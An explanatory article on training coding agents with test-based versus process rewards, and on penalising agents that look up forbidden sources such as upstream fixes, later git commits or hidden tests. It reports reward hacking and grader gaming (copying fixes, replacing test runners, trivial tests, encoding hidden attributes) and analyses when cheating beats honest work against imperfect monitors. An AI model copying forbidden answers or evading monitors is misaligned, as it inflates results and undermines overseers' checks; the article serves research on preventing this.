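# Scoring the Process or the Result: Training and Evaluating Coding Agents, and Penalties for Looking Up Forbidden Information

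## How coding agents are trained and graded

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For software tasks, the score usually comes from running a test suite on the finished code. Tests cost little to run and need no human judge, but they don't show whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it from a web page or a later version of the same code.

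The alternative is to score the trajectory, the full record of one run. It includes the agent's commands, file reads, network requests and edits, and any visible reasoning (or chain of thought), the text a model writes while thinking. The dispute is over whether that record should affect the score, and in particular whether an agent should lose reward for consulting sources the task forbids.

### From pull request to task

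A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which its maintainers review and then merge or reject. On GitHub, many pull requests answer an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such pairs into problems for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 lines.

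Automation has since produced far larger sets of tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 807,693 tasks built from more than 52,000 projects. Its pipeline splits each pull request into a fix patch and a test patch (a patch is a file listing lines to change). An AI agent then writes a checking script, which must fail on the faulty code and succeed on the repaired code. The pipeline also rejects scripts that only search the source files for the expected text, because they never run the program.

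The agent under training receives the issue text and the project at its base commit, the saved version from before the fix. It works in a sandbox, an isolated container on a server. The harness, ordinary code around the model, runs each command the model issues and returns the output, until the model answers without issuing another command. At Amazon, the training system then extracts the agent's patch, applies it in a second sandbox, restores the official tests and runs them (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Sandman*). It discards changes to test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

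This final check is the verifier, which decides whether the result counts as a success. Under the usual rule, which *Li²SAO* (2026) gives in exact form, the score is 1 if every test that should go from failing to passing does so and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise.

Verifiers make mistakes. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that the human fix passes and that an empty patch fails. In SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, the empty patch passed on two tasks. Fifteen of the 500 human fixes also received different verdicts under different running conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access. Task instructions can also omit something the tests require. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a task whose entire instruction was "do-while loop", but whose tests also required an operator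 it didn't mention.

### Learning from a pass or a fail

A common way to train on such a signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well a run ought to do. GRPO drops the second model and compares runs with one another:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. The coding set-up in *WEAVE* (2026) uses eight attempts.
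2. The verifier scores each attempt.
3. The training system subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the attempt's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the choices in runs with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in runs with a negative advantage less probable.

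If two runs out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25, and each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A task is therefore useful for training only if the model solves it some of the time, but not always.

*VeriGate* (2026) notes that when each run gets a single score, GRPO gives every step in that run the same advantage. A wasted command in a passing run therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one, and so does a command that opened the upstream fix (the repair in the original public project).

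### Outcome rewards, process rewards and penalties

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final result. Write V for the verifier's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

R = V

A process reward depends on steps within the trajectory, and it can be positive or negative. If a scorer gives the first step p₁, the second p₂ and so on through n steps, the total is:

R = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

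*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewards of this sort, using a trained model to score each reasoning step. The advantage at any point in the answer was the sum of the normalised scores from there to the end.

A third formula keeps the outcome reward and subtracts something when a monitor fires. A monitor is a rule, a model or a detector reading a model's internal activity, and its job is to flag unwanted behaviour in a trajectory. With M equal to 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, and λ for the size of the penalty:

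R = V − λM

The phrase "process supervision" can refer to three rather different practices, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Rewarding useful steps means giving the agent credit for progress, such as reproducing the bug or finding the faulty function. This requires a way to judge which steps are useful. If a trained model scores the steps, the agent can learn to earn high scores without doing the work. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided learned reward models for both outcomes and steps in reasoning tasks, because such models had led to reward hacking in large training runs.

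To penalise prohibited acts, a grader needs only a short list of them and evidence that the agent did one. An agent that does nothing on the list is not penalised, even if it debugs clumsily. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes deductions for runs that exceed the turn limit and for commands in an invalid format. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* checks commands, network requests, git operations and file access against a list of patterns, such as opening the original pull request.

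Scoring the visible reasoning means judging what the model writes. In mathematics this is hard to tell apart from rewarding useful steps, because the written steps are the work, which may be why both came to share one name. With a coding agent the two are easier to tell apart, because an action such as opening a web page leaves a trace in the network log whether or not the model wrote about it beforehand.

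### Two runs with the same patch

In a hypothetical example, six of eight runs on one task fail, and the other two produce identical patches that pass every test. In one passing run, the agent reproduces the bug, traces it to a function and repairs it, while in the other, the agent downloads the upstream fix and copies it. The table gives each run's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets where the example specifies all eight scores.

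| Scoring rule | Debugging run | Lookup run |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Outcome reward, penalty of 0.5 | 1 (+2.33) | 0.5 (+0.90) |
| Outcome reward, penalty of 1 | 1 (+2.65) | 0 (−0.38) |
| Outcome reward, penalty of 2 | 1 (+2.00) | −1 (−2.00) |
| 0.25 each for reproducing the bug, locating it, editing the code and testing the edit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score for visible reasoning | High if the text describes sound debugging | Low if the text mentions the lookup, possibly high if it does not |

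Under the outcome reward, training strengthens both habits equally. With a penalty of 0.5, GRPO still reinforces the lookup run, because most of the group failed and the run scores well above the group average. Any penalty below about 0.86 has the same effect in this group. A penalty of 1 gives the lookup run the same score as the honest failures, and a penalty of 2 gives it a lower one.

The larger penalty does harm when the monitor raises a false alarm, flagging a run that did nothing wrong. With a penalty of 2, a false alarm on the debugging run would give a correct, honest solution a lower score than six failures.

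The step rewards distinguish the two runs only if the second agent skips the ordinary steps. If it read the fix and then reproduced the bug only to look as if it were debugging, it could earn the full reward of 1. A failed run that reproduced the bug, located it and tested a wrong edit would also earn 1, the same as the successful debugging run, unless the trainer added the test result to the total.

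Graders can use the same monitor on finished models to split the ordinary pass rate into two parts. The clean pass rate is the share of runs that pass the verifier without a flag, and the flagged pass rate is the share that pass with one. *The Verification Horizon* calls these "clean resolved" and "hacked resolved". Both depend on the monitor's accuracy, since a passing run counts as clean if the monitor misses a forbidden lookup.

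### Forbidden sources and their lawful look-alikes

Forbidden information access means consulting a source that would reveal the answer or the grading when the task prohibits using that source. It is one form of reward hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes "solution contamination", in which an agent reaches information it was not meant to have, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. Rewriting a test so that it passes, or hard-coding the value a test expects, is grader gaming and doesn't require looking up forbidden information.

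| Forbidden source | How an agent reaches it | Lawful look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| The original fix | Downloading the pull request's changes, or installing a newer release of the library under repair and reading its source | Installing packages that the project needs; reading the source code of a dependency |
| Later commits | Searching branches and tags from after the base commit, or recovering unlisted commits from git's storage | Reading the base commit and its ancestors to find when a bug appeared |
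| Hidden tests and grading code | Searching the disk for test files or the grading script | Running the project's visible tests; writing new ones |
| Published answers | Searching for the exact issue title, or for a walkthrough of the task | Reading documentation; studying a solution to a similar problem |

The agent's own copy of the project often already contains later commits. Task builders usually clone the whole upstream repository and reset it to the base commit, but Git, the version-control program, does not erase anything during the reset. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the later commits stay in storage until a clean-up removes them, even after someone deletes the branch that pointed to them.

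Cutting off the network closes some of the other routes, but it also removes legitimate tools. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports disabling the network for tasks that can be solved without an outside connection. But in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team calls a complete ban unreasonable because agents need to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install dependencies, then found OpenAI's o3 using a package installer to download the latest version of the library it was supposed to fix.

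Researchers disagree about what counts as honest work. Gui accepts a routine listing of the full project history, even if it reveals later commits, while *The Verification Horizon* lists the same family of commands as evidence of history mining. *FrogNano* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting content as a leak only if it postdates the base commit, concerns the same issue and influenced the submission. Researchers also disagree about fixes that the model recalls from its training data. Gui treats using them as honest, since the model had the knowledge before the run began. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count a recalled fix as a shortcut once the agent acts on it, but not if the agent merely speculates about what the upstream code might look like.

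Even the whole trajectory doesn't always show whether an agent cheated. Adams, Patankar and Martin describe one such case from the AI company Poolside in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. An agent working on a graphics task searched for similar problems and found a published program that had inspired the task but was not identical to it. Relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill, and they declined to call this cheating outright.

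Much of the difficulty comes from tasks that do not specify what agents may look up. The default prompt that Ludwig and colleagues tested neither allowed nor forbade looking for outside solutions, and attempts to find them fell sharply once the researchers added an explicit ban. CAISI also gave agents faulty instructions. It never told them not to search for the answers to one set of security puzzles. On another benchmark, it forbade looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code.

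Official definitions of cheating differ on how much an unstated rule matters. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what was in the prompt or what the model understood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counts actions that are out of scope or explicitly disallowed. It found that models often described such actions as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood what was allowed.

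CAISI's definition suits measurement, because a copied answer inflates a score whether or not anyone banned copying, but it is a poor basis for a training penalty. An agent that loses reward under a rule it was never given has no way to tell what the rule covers, and it may learn to avoid documentation and old commits as well. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts forbidding task-specific online solutions and copying from elsewhere in the git history. This reduced the cheating but did not end it. They also valued the sentence because they could fairly penalise an agent for cheating once it had been told what counted as cheating.

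## Arguments for scoring results and for scoring the work

A test suite checks whether code works, regardless of who wrote it or how, so scoring results does not require a theory of good debugging. The case for scoring the work starts from the question of whether the agent could also fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

### What a pass is evidence of

A developer who reports that an agent passes 46% of a benchmark usually wants readers to infer that it could fix a similar share of new bugs. That follows only if the agent worked out its answers. Suppose an agent can solve 40% of tasks unaided and copies the published fix in one run out of ten, whatever the task. Its pass rate is 0.9 × 40% + 10%, or 46%. If it copies just as often but only on tasks it would otherwise fail, its pass rate is 50%. In either case, it will solve 40% of tasks on a company's private code, which has no published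 fix to copy.

One reply is that looking things up is a skill. An engineer who finds that a library's maintainers have already fixed a bug will normally use their fix, and a user with that bug would want an agent to do the same. This is a good reason to allow copying in some tasks. But the 46% score still mixes the ability to find fixes with the ability to write them, in unknown proportions, and it predicts performance only where fixes are as easy to find as they were in the benchmark.

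Another reply is that developers should remove the leaks and keep scoring results, since an agent can't pass by copying an answer it can't reach. Before it turned to monitoring, the Qwen Team tried this by restricting network access and removing later commits from the project histories. In *The Verification Horizon*, it judged these measures insufficient because stronger models find shortcuts that are hard to anticipate. Cleaning the environment is still worth doing first because it leaves fewer cases for a monitor to catch.

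The record of a run also has limits as evidence. An agent may recall a fix from its training data and then write out a plausible investigation that leads to it. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper on supervising how language models reason about scientific questions, points out that nobody can verify that a chain of thought was causally necessary for the answer. A clean trajectory therefore rules out some ways of obtaining the answer, such as downloading it, but does not prove that the agent derived it.

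### Which of many steps mattered

A run can contain a hundred commands, and the verifier returns one number at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, scoring each step speeds up learning much less than one would expect.

They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded runs, labeled with either the true reward for every step or only the total for each run. If it has only the totals, the learner can search a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step scores add up most closely to them, then use that function to fill in the missing step rewards. Any training method that needs step rewards can then use the completed data.

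The theorem limits how far the filled-in rewards can mislead. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the gap between the estimated and true average reward of π is at most:

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the recorded runs cover the behaviour of π. The result depends on these conditions:

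- One fixed policy produced all the recorded runs, independently of one another.
- The total for each run equals the sum of its true step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.
- C is finite and not too large. To find C, take each pair of a state and an action, divide how often π produces it by how often the recording policy did, and keep the largest ratio. If π relies on an action that never occurs in the recordings, C is infinite.

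Surprisingly, an estimate that fits the totals well must also fit the parts consistently. In a single run, it could overvalue step 3 by 0.4, undervalue step 9 by 0.4 and still get the total right. But many runs pass through the same state, arriving and leaving by different routes. For the totals to come out right on every combination of routes, the error before that state must be nearly the same for every route in, and the error after it must be nearly the same for every route out.

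"No harder" here means that Jia and colleagues rule out an exponential disadvantage for outcome scores but allow a polynomial one. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, the factor of H^(3/2) in the error becomes H³ in the number of runs needed. Doubling the length of the runs could therefore require eight times as many of them to keep the same guarantee. The theorem also concerns only how much data a learner needs, and doesn't show that GRPO or any other common method uses that data well.

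The coverage condition fits language models poorly. When the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the entire run. Jia and colleagues note that C then measures coverage over whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Much the same problem applies to coding agents. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same state, but an agent's context holds every command and output, so two runs rarely share a state after the first few steps.

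A coding agent in reinforcement learning also collects new runs as it trains. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and gives an algorithm that learns from each run's total reward alone. The number of runs it needs grows polynomially with the length of the task and with a related measure of coverage. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which a learner with step rewards needs a number of runs proportional to roughly d², where d is the number of parameters in the reward function, while a learner with only totals needs a number exponential in d. Whether a single end score is enough therefore depends on the structure of the problem, and nobody has shown which kind of problem software tasks are.

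For forbidden lookups, the theorem's most important condition is that the total adds up the rewards the designer wants to give. When an agent copies the upstream fix and passes, the verifier returns 1, although the designer would have scored the lookup below zero. More data would not fix this, because the agent would only learn the wrong reward more precisely.

Step scores that a program computes from outcomes have the same fault. A popular method restarts the agent many times from a given point and records how often it succeeds. A step's advantage is the change it causes in that success rate. Jia and colleagues prove that a trainer can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best, whereas using the plain success rate after each step can lead the agent to worse behaviour. But if an agent has a 30% chance of passing before it reads the upstream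 fix and a 95% chance afterwards, the lookup earns +0.65. That is probably the highest score of any step in the run, so these finer scores would teach the agent to cheat sooner.

### Strategies nobody foresaw

An outcome reward strengthens whatever behaviour precedes a pass, including methods that the designer never thought of. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review of runs by a Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks found that about 60% passed overall. The agent retrieved a solution, such as the original patch, in 4.3% of runs, and 72% of those passed. Only 41% of runs in which it tampered with the test harness passed. These associations are weak (the correlation between retrieving a solution and passing was 0.054), and the higher pass rate with retrieval may be partly because tasks with easily found fixes were also easier to solve. Still, a reward that depends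 only on passing will tend to favour retrieval if retrieval helps at all.

Stuhlmüller and Byun generalise from this kind of problem in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022). They argue that developers should build AI systems from parts whose roles people understand, and should judge each part by how well it fills its role. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which people expected to work because engineers understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. AI systems built this way could take on tasks whose results arrive decades later, and they would have no outcome measure to game.

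The first of these benefits is small for bug fixing, where a test result arrives within minutes. The second is the relevant one, but it depends on a design that coding agents don't have. Ought had in mind tasks that developers split into pieces with separate checks, whereas in a coding agent a single model chooses every command, and anyone reading the trajectory has to reconstruct the purpose of each step. In the essay, Ought also acknowledges that training a whole system on one overall measure can almost always improve that measure, and that structured systems had lost to this approach in computer vision and language processing. Coding agents have so far followed the same pattern.

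Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however much later they arrive:

credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

MONA cuts off the future rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the step is likely to be:

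credit for step t = r(t) + approval(t)

The agent can still learn to plan, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer before anyone knows how they turn out.

One of the experiments involved coding. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a short Python problem and then wrote a solution. A language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem, and the solution's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then solutions that did little more than pass them. It scored well in training but poorly on separate, thorough tests. Under MONA, the solution's score no longer affected the credit for writing the tests. The model scored lower in training but better on the thorough tests,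 even though the same graders scored both methods in the same way. The pattern appeared across ten runs of each method. However, the task had only two steps, and the researchers had to prompt the model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve.

A second experiment shows how easily the protection fails. A model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality helped predict the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, making the same finances look worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a language model read the summary and gave the approval. The hinting returned when the researchers instead based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model decided from the summary, because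 approval then measured the outcome, as it did with scores computed from restarted runs.

MONA's effect on a forbidden lookup would depend on whether the agent looked up the fix and used it in separate steps. If the agent downloads the upstream fix in one step and applies it in a later one, the reward for the download depends only on the overseer's assessment of it, not on whether the tests later pass. But an agent can download and apply a patch in one command, and MONA does not help against cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this for a solution that hard-codes the expected test outputs. In such cases the overseer has to recognise the forbidden act, as an ordinary monitor would.

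One drawback of the method is that an agent trained for approval in advance would probably never learn a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took that move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. But they warn that a capable agent trained against a monitor may learn to do the unwanted thing without being detected.

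### Why developers kept to results

The best-known argument for scoring results came from practice. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, it gave three reasons for dropping process reward models, which are trained models that score each step of reasoning:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
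3. A learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes additional resources.

DeepSeek's reasons appear under the heading of unsuccessful attempts, where it notes that the failure doesn't show the approach can't work. The reasons come mainly from mathematics and other reasoning problems. DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long to run.

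The third reason also applies to test suites, which are stand-ins for what the user wants and which agents also game. *The Verification Horizon* compares verifiers on whether they are easy to run at the scale training requires, faithful to the user's intention, and hard to game. Tests are easy to run at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user intends. Language-model judges are also easy to run at scale and are more faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them. On this account, choosing between tests and step scores means choosing which weaknesses to accept. One advantage of tests is that they run the code, so an agent can't pass them just by giving a persuasive explanation.

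Another objection is that step scores tie the agent to the judge's idea of good work. A judge that awards points for reproducing the bug before editing will give a lower score to an agent that finds the fault by reading the source, even if its patch is better. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that training on human-written solutions can limit a model, because people often leave out their reflection and checking. A version trained without such solutions developed those habits through reinforcement learning on outcomes. This evidence is about imitation, not step scores, but a judge with fixed criteria could restrict a model in a similar way.

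DeepSeek later returned to scoring the work for mathematical proofs, because a correct final answer can follow from a bad argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that writes proofs and learns from a second model trained to find faults in them. A further check, called meta-verification, filters out reported faults that aren't real. To keep the second model from falling behind as the proofs improved, the team used more computing power to check difficult new proofs and trained it on the results, without human annotation. This addresses the earlier complaints about labelling and retraining but requires more computation.

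The example applies only partly to software. In a proof, the steps are the product, so a faulty step makes the proof invalid. A user who asks for a bug fix receives a patch, which can be good even if the agent's investigation was clumsy. This is the best reason for leaving the quality of an agent's debugging out of its score.

### Forbidding a few acts

Most of these objections concern grading every step for quality, and they don't apply to a rule that forbids only a few specific acts. The log records each command or network request as a separate entry, so nobody has to decide where a step begins or whether it was a good one. The agent can still use any strategy that doesn't involve a forbidden source.

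The gaming objection still applies. If the monitor is a fixed list of patterns, training can favour a route that isn't on the list, such as a mirror of the project at another address. If the monitor is a trained model, training can favour routes that the model fails to recognise.

A penalty also leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved, and can make it worse. Under GRPO, subtracting a penalty from the run's total reward lowers the credit for every step, so one lookup can reduce the credit for twenty sound debugging commands. A trainer could instead use the log to find the offending command and penalize only that command. This would avoid discouraging the rest of the run, but the sound commands would still get credit for a pass that the agent achieved by copying.

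The main argument that it is unfair to penalise an agent for breaking a rule it was never told is that the penalty gives it little idea of what to avoid. One defence is that training regularly enforces unstated rules. For example, hidden tests often check requirements that the issue doesn't mention. Users also won't list every source they consider off limits, so it would be useful for an agent to recognise some limits without instruction, much as a student knows not to look for the answer sheet.

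The same act can be cheating in one task and good practice in another. Reading the original pull request defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but it is the natural first step when a user asks an agent to port a fix to an older version of a library. Stating the rule in the prompt makes the penalty fairer. It also makes the penalty more useful, because if some prompts forbid the lookup and others allow it, and the monitor enforces each prompt's rule, the agent gets more reward by following its instructions.

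### When honest work is the better bet

A simple model shows how large the penalty needs to be. Let G be the extra reward for passing compared with failing, P the penalty for a flag, and s the chance that an honest attempt passes. Assume that cheating always produces a pass. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, so that it catches a cheating run with probability a and wrongly flags an honest one with probability 1 − a. Measured from the score of an unflagged failure, the average rewards are:

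- cheating: G − aP
- honest work: sG − (1 − a)P

Honest work is the better bet when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

P(2a − 1) > G(1 − s)

The left-hand side is the extra penalty an agent can expect if it cheats, and the right-hand side is the reward it gives up by working honestly. If the monitor is no better than a coin toss, a is 0.5 and the left-hand side is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

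Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide real figures. In their coding experiments, the cheat was to replace the function that ran the tests. This is grader gaming and involves no forbidden lookup, but the arithmetic is the same. The model earned 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled, so a pass was worth 3.5 and a failed attempt that compiled was worth 0.5. They set the standard penalty equal to the reward for correctness, which makes it 3.0 as well. For a monitor with 90% accuracy and an honest solve rate of about 35%, the sums are:

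- cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8
- trying: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

These match the values Wong and colleagues report. In the inequality, G is 3.0 rather than 3.5 because honest failures and successful cheats both receive the 0.5 for compiling. The left side is 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the right side is 3.0 × 0.65 = 1.95, so the inequality favors honest work by 0.45.

That margin depends heavily on how hard the task is. The next table keeps the rewards fixed and varies the solve rate. The 49% and 20% rates are the model's starting performance on the easiest and hardest of the study's three training sets.

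| Honest solve rate | Average reward for trying (90% accuracy, penalty 3.0) | Average reward for cheating (90% accuracy, penalty 3.0) | Penalty needed at 90% accuracy | Penalty needed at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.67 | 0.80 | more than 1.91 | more than 3.83 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 | more than 2.44 | more than 4.88 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | more than 3.00 | more than 6.00 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.80 | more than 3.56 | more than 7.13 |
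| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | more than 3.75 | more than 7.50 |

At a solve rate of 20%, cheating and working honestly have the same expected reward, and below that cheating has the higher one. The possible results of a single run explain the bottom row. With a penalty of 3.0, an honest agent that can't solve the task receives 0.5, or −2.5 if the monitor flags it by mistake. An agent that cheats receives 3.5 if it isn't caught and 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 if it is. Cheating on an impossible task therefore carries no risk unless the penalty is larger than the reward for passing.

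A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because monitors rarely make both kinds of error equally often. If d is the share of cheating runs that the monitor catches and f is the share of honest runs that it flags, the condition becomes P(d − f) > G(1 − s). One of the judges that Wong and colleagues tested, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, was about 86% accurate before training. With a = 0.86 and the other values as before, the original inequality favours honest work. But this judge caught only 67% of the cheating responses and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others. At those rates, the left side is about 1.91 and the right side is 1.95, so the new inequality slightly favours cheating. Unstated rules make this worse by raising f, because the monitor also flags agents that consult old commits in good faith.

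A developer could give the agent a third option by rewarding it for stopping and reporting that it can't finish the task by permitted means. OpenAI has built graders that reward stopping safely. Suppose stopping is worth 1.0 in total and the monitor never flags a run that stops. Cheating is worth 0.8, so it is never the best choice, however hard the task. Trying is worth 0.2 + 3s, which is more than 1.0 when the solve rate s is above about 27%. Below that rate, the agent does best to stop.

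If the reward for stopping is below 0.8, cheating still has the highest expected reward on impossible tasks. If it is above 1.25, the agent gives up on tasks that it would solve 35% of the time. Even at 1.0, the agent has reason to abandon tasks that it would solve in one attempt out of five, and it needs to attempt some of those tasks in training to improve. The developer also has to check that the agent made a reasonable effort before stopping.

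The model leaves out GRPO's group averaging. Suppose that in sixteen attempts at an impossible task, the group size in the study, one attempt cheats, the other fifteen fail honestly, and the monitor raises no false alarms. With a penalty of 3.0, a caught cheat scores 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to discourage the cheat. If the monitor misses the cheat, its advantage is about +3.87. With any penalty above 3.0, a caught cheat has an advantage of about −3.87. A penalty of 40 has the same effect in this group as a penalty of 4, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. The effect depends instead on whether a caught cheat scores below an honest failure, and on how often the monitor catches it.

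The model also assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues built their 90% monitor by flipping one in ten correct labels at random, which left no pattern for the agent to exploit. Real monitors' errors do follow patterns, and in the same study agents learned to evade real monitors during training, so a monitor that starts out accurate enough may not stay so. With false alarms at 10% and a solve rate of 35%, cheating is worth more than trying once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheating runs. At 60%, cheating is worth 3.5 − 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.7, compared with 1.25 for trying.

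## Experiments that reward good steps

The debate about scoring steps began in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school problems, giving feedback either on each written step or only on the final answer. The two methods produced about the same share of wrong answers, and final-answer feedback needed less labelling. But the team needed step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get sound reasoning. Compared with the previous best results, the team reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among solutions with the right answer from 14.0% to 3.4%.

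Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 solution steps, and the team trained one scoring model on those labels and another on final answers. For each test problem, each model selected the solution it scored highest from 1,860 attempts. The model trained on steps selected a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote among the attempts.

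Lightman's scorer only ranked finished solutions. Later researchers trained models with step scores and replaced most of the human labels with automatic ones. Their reason for wanting step scores also changed. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, point out that a model can reach a correct mathematical answer through faulty reasoning, while a faulty program is unlikely to pass several unit tests. They wanted step scores mainly because a model otherwise learns nothing from a program that fails its tests. Their point about unit tests is weaker for an agent that can find the tests or a published fix.

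### Scores from running the code

To label a line of code, Dai and colleagues kept the program up to that line and had the model finish it 20 times. If any of the 20 versions passed all the tests, they labelled the opening as correct. They used a binary search to find where the program went wrong. For example, if the model can complete a five-line program correctly when given the first three lines but not the first four, lines 4 and 5 get a negative label. The labels depend on the model as well as the code, since a correct opening is labelled wrong if none of the model's 20 attempts passes the tests.

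They trained a scorer on these labels and added its line scores to the test result. The line scores had a weight of 0.25 for programs that failed, which got no credit from the tests, and 0.025 for programs that passed. Pass rates rose on three benchmarks for two small models.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, made labels without repeated completions. They had a teacher model alter or restructure lines and blocks of a program, then took the label from the result of running each version. Reinforcement learning with these labels did better on complex tasks than learning from outcomes alone. Both studies concerned writing programs, a simpler task than searching a large codebase for a fault.

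An agent that runs commands gets feedback on some steps automatically, because many bad commands produce an error message. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*, used syntax errors and runtime exceptions to adjust the credit for individual steps, and kept the outcome reward for the whole run. In AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents operate everyday apps by writing code, their 32-billion-parameter agent beat an agent built on OpenAI's o1 by 12.7% on the harder test set. It beat the best earlier 32-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning by 3.7%. The second comparison is more informative because the two models were the same size, but it still compares whole methods, not the step signals alone. Error messages could also mislead a trainer in bug fixing, where reproducing a crash is useful.

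Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, scored unfinished work with the hidden tests:

1. The agent attempts an issue eight times, and the training system runs the hidden tests on the eight final patches.
2. Tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches form one group. A group gets more weight if fewer distinct kinds of patch pass it, and none if every patch does.
3. Whenever the agent runs tests of its own, the system saves a copy of the code, and later runs the hidden tests on that copy.
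4. The steps that led to a copy receive its score minus the average final score of the other seven runs.

Suppose the other runs have an average score of 0.4. An agent gets its code to 0.7, then breaks something and finishes at 0.3. The early work receives +0.3 and the later edits receive −0.1. Scoring only the final patch would give every step −0.1.

The weights matter because training collapsed under a simpler reward, the share of tests passed. Most tests in a project check features that already work, so the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Under the simpler reward, 58.3% of the positive credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

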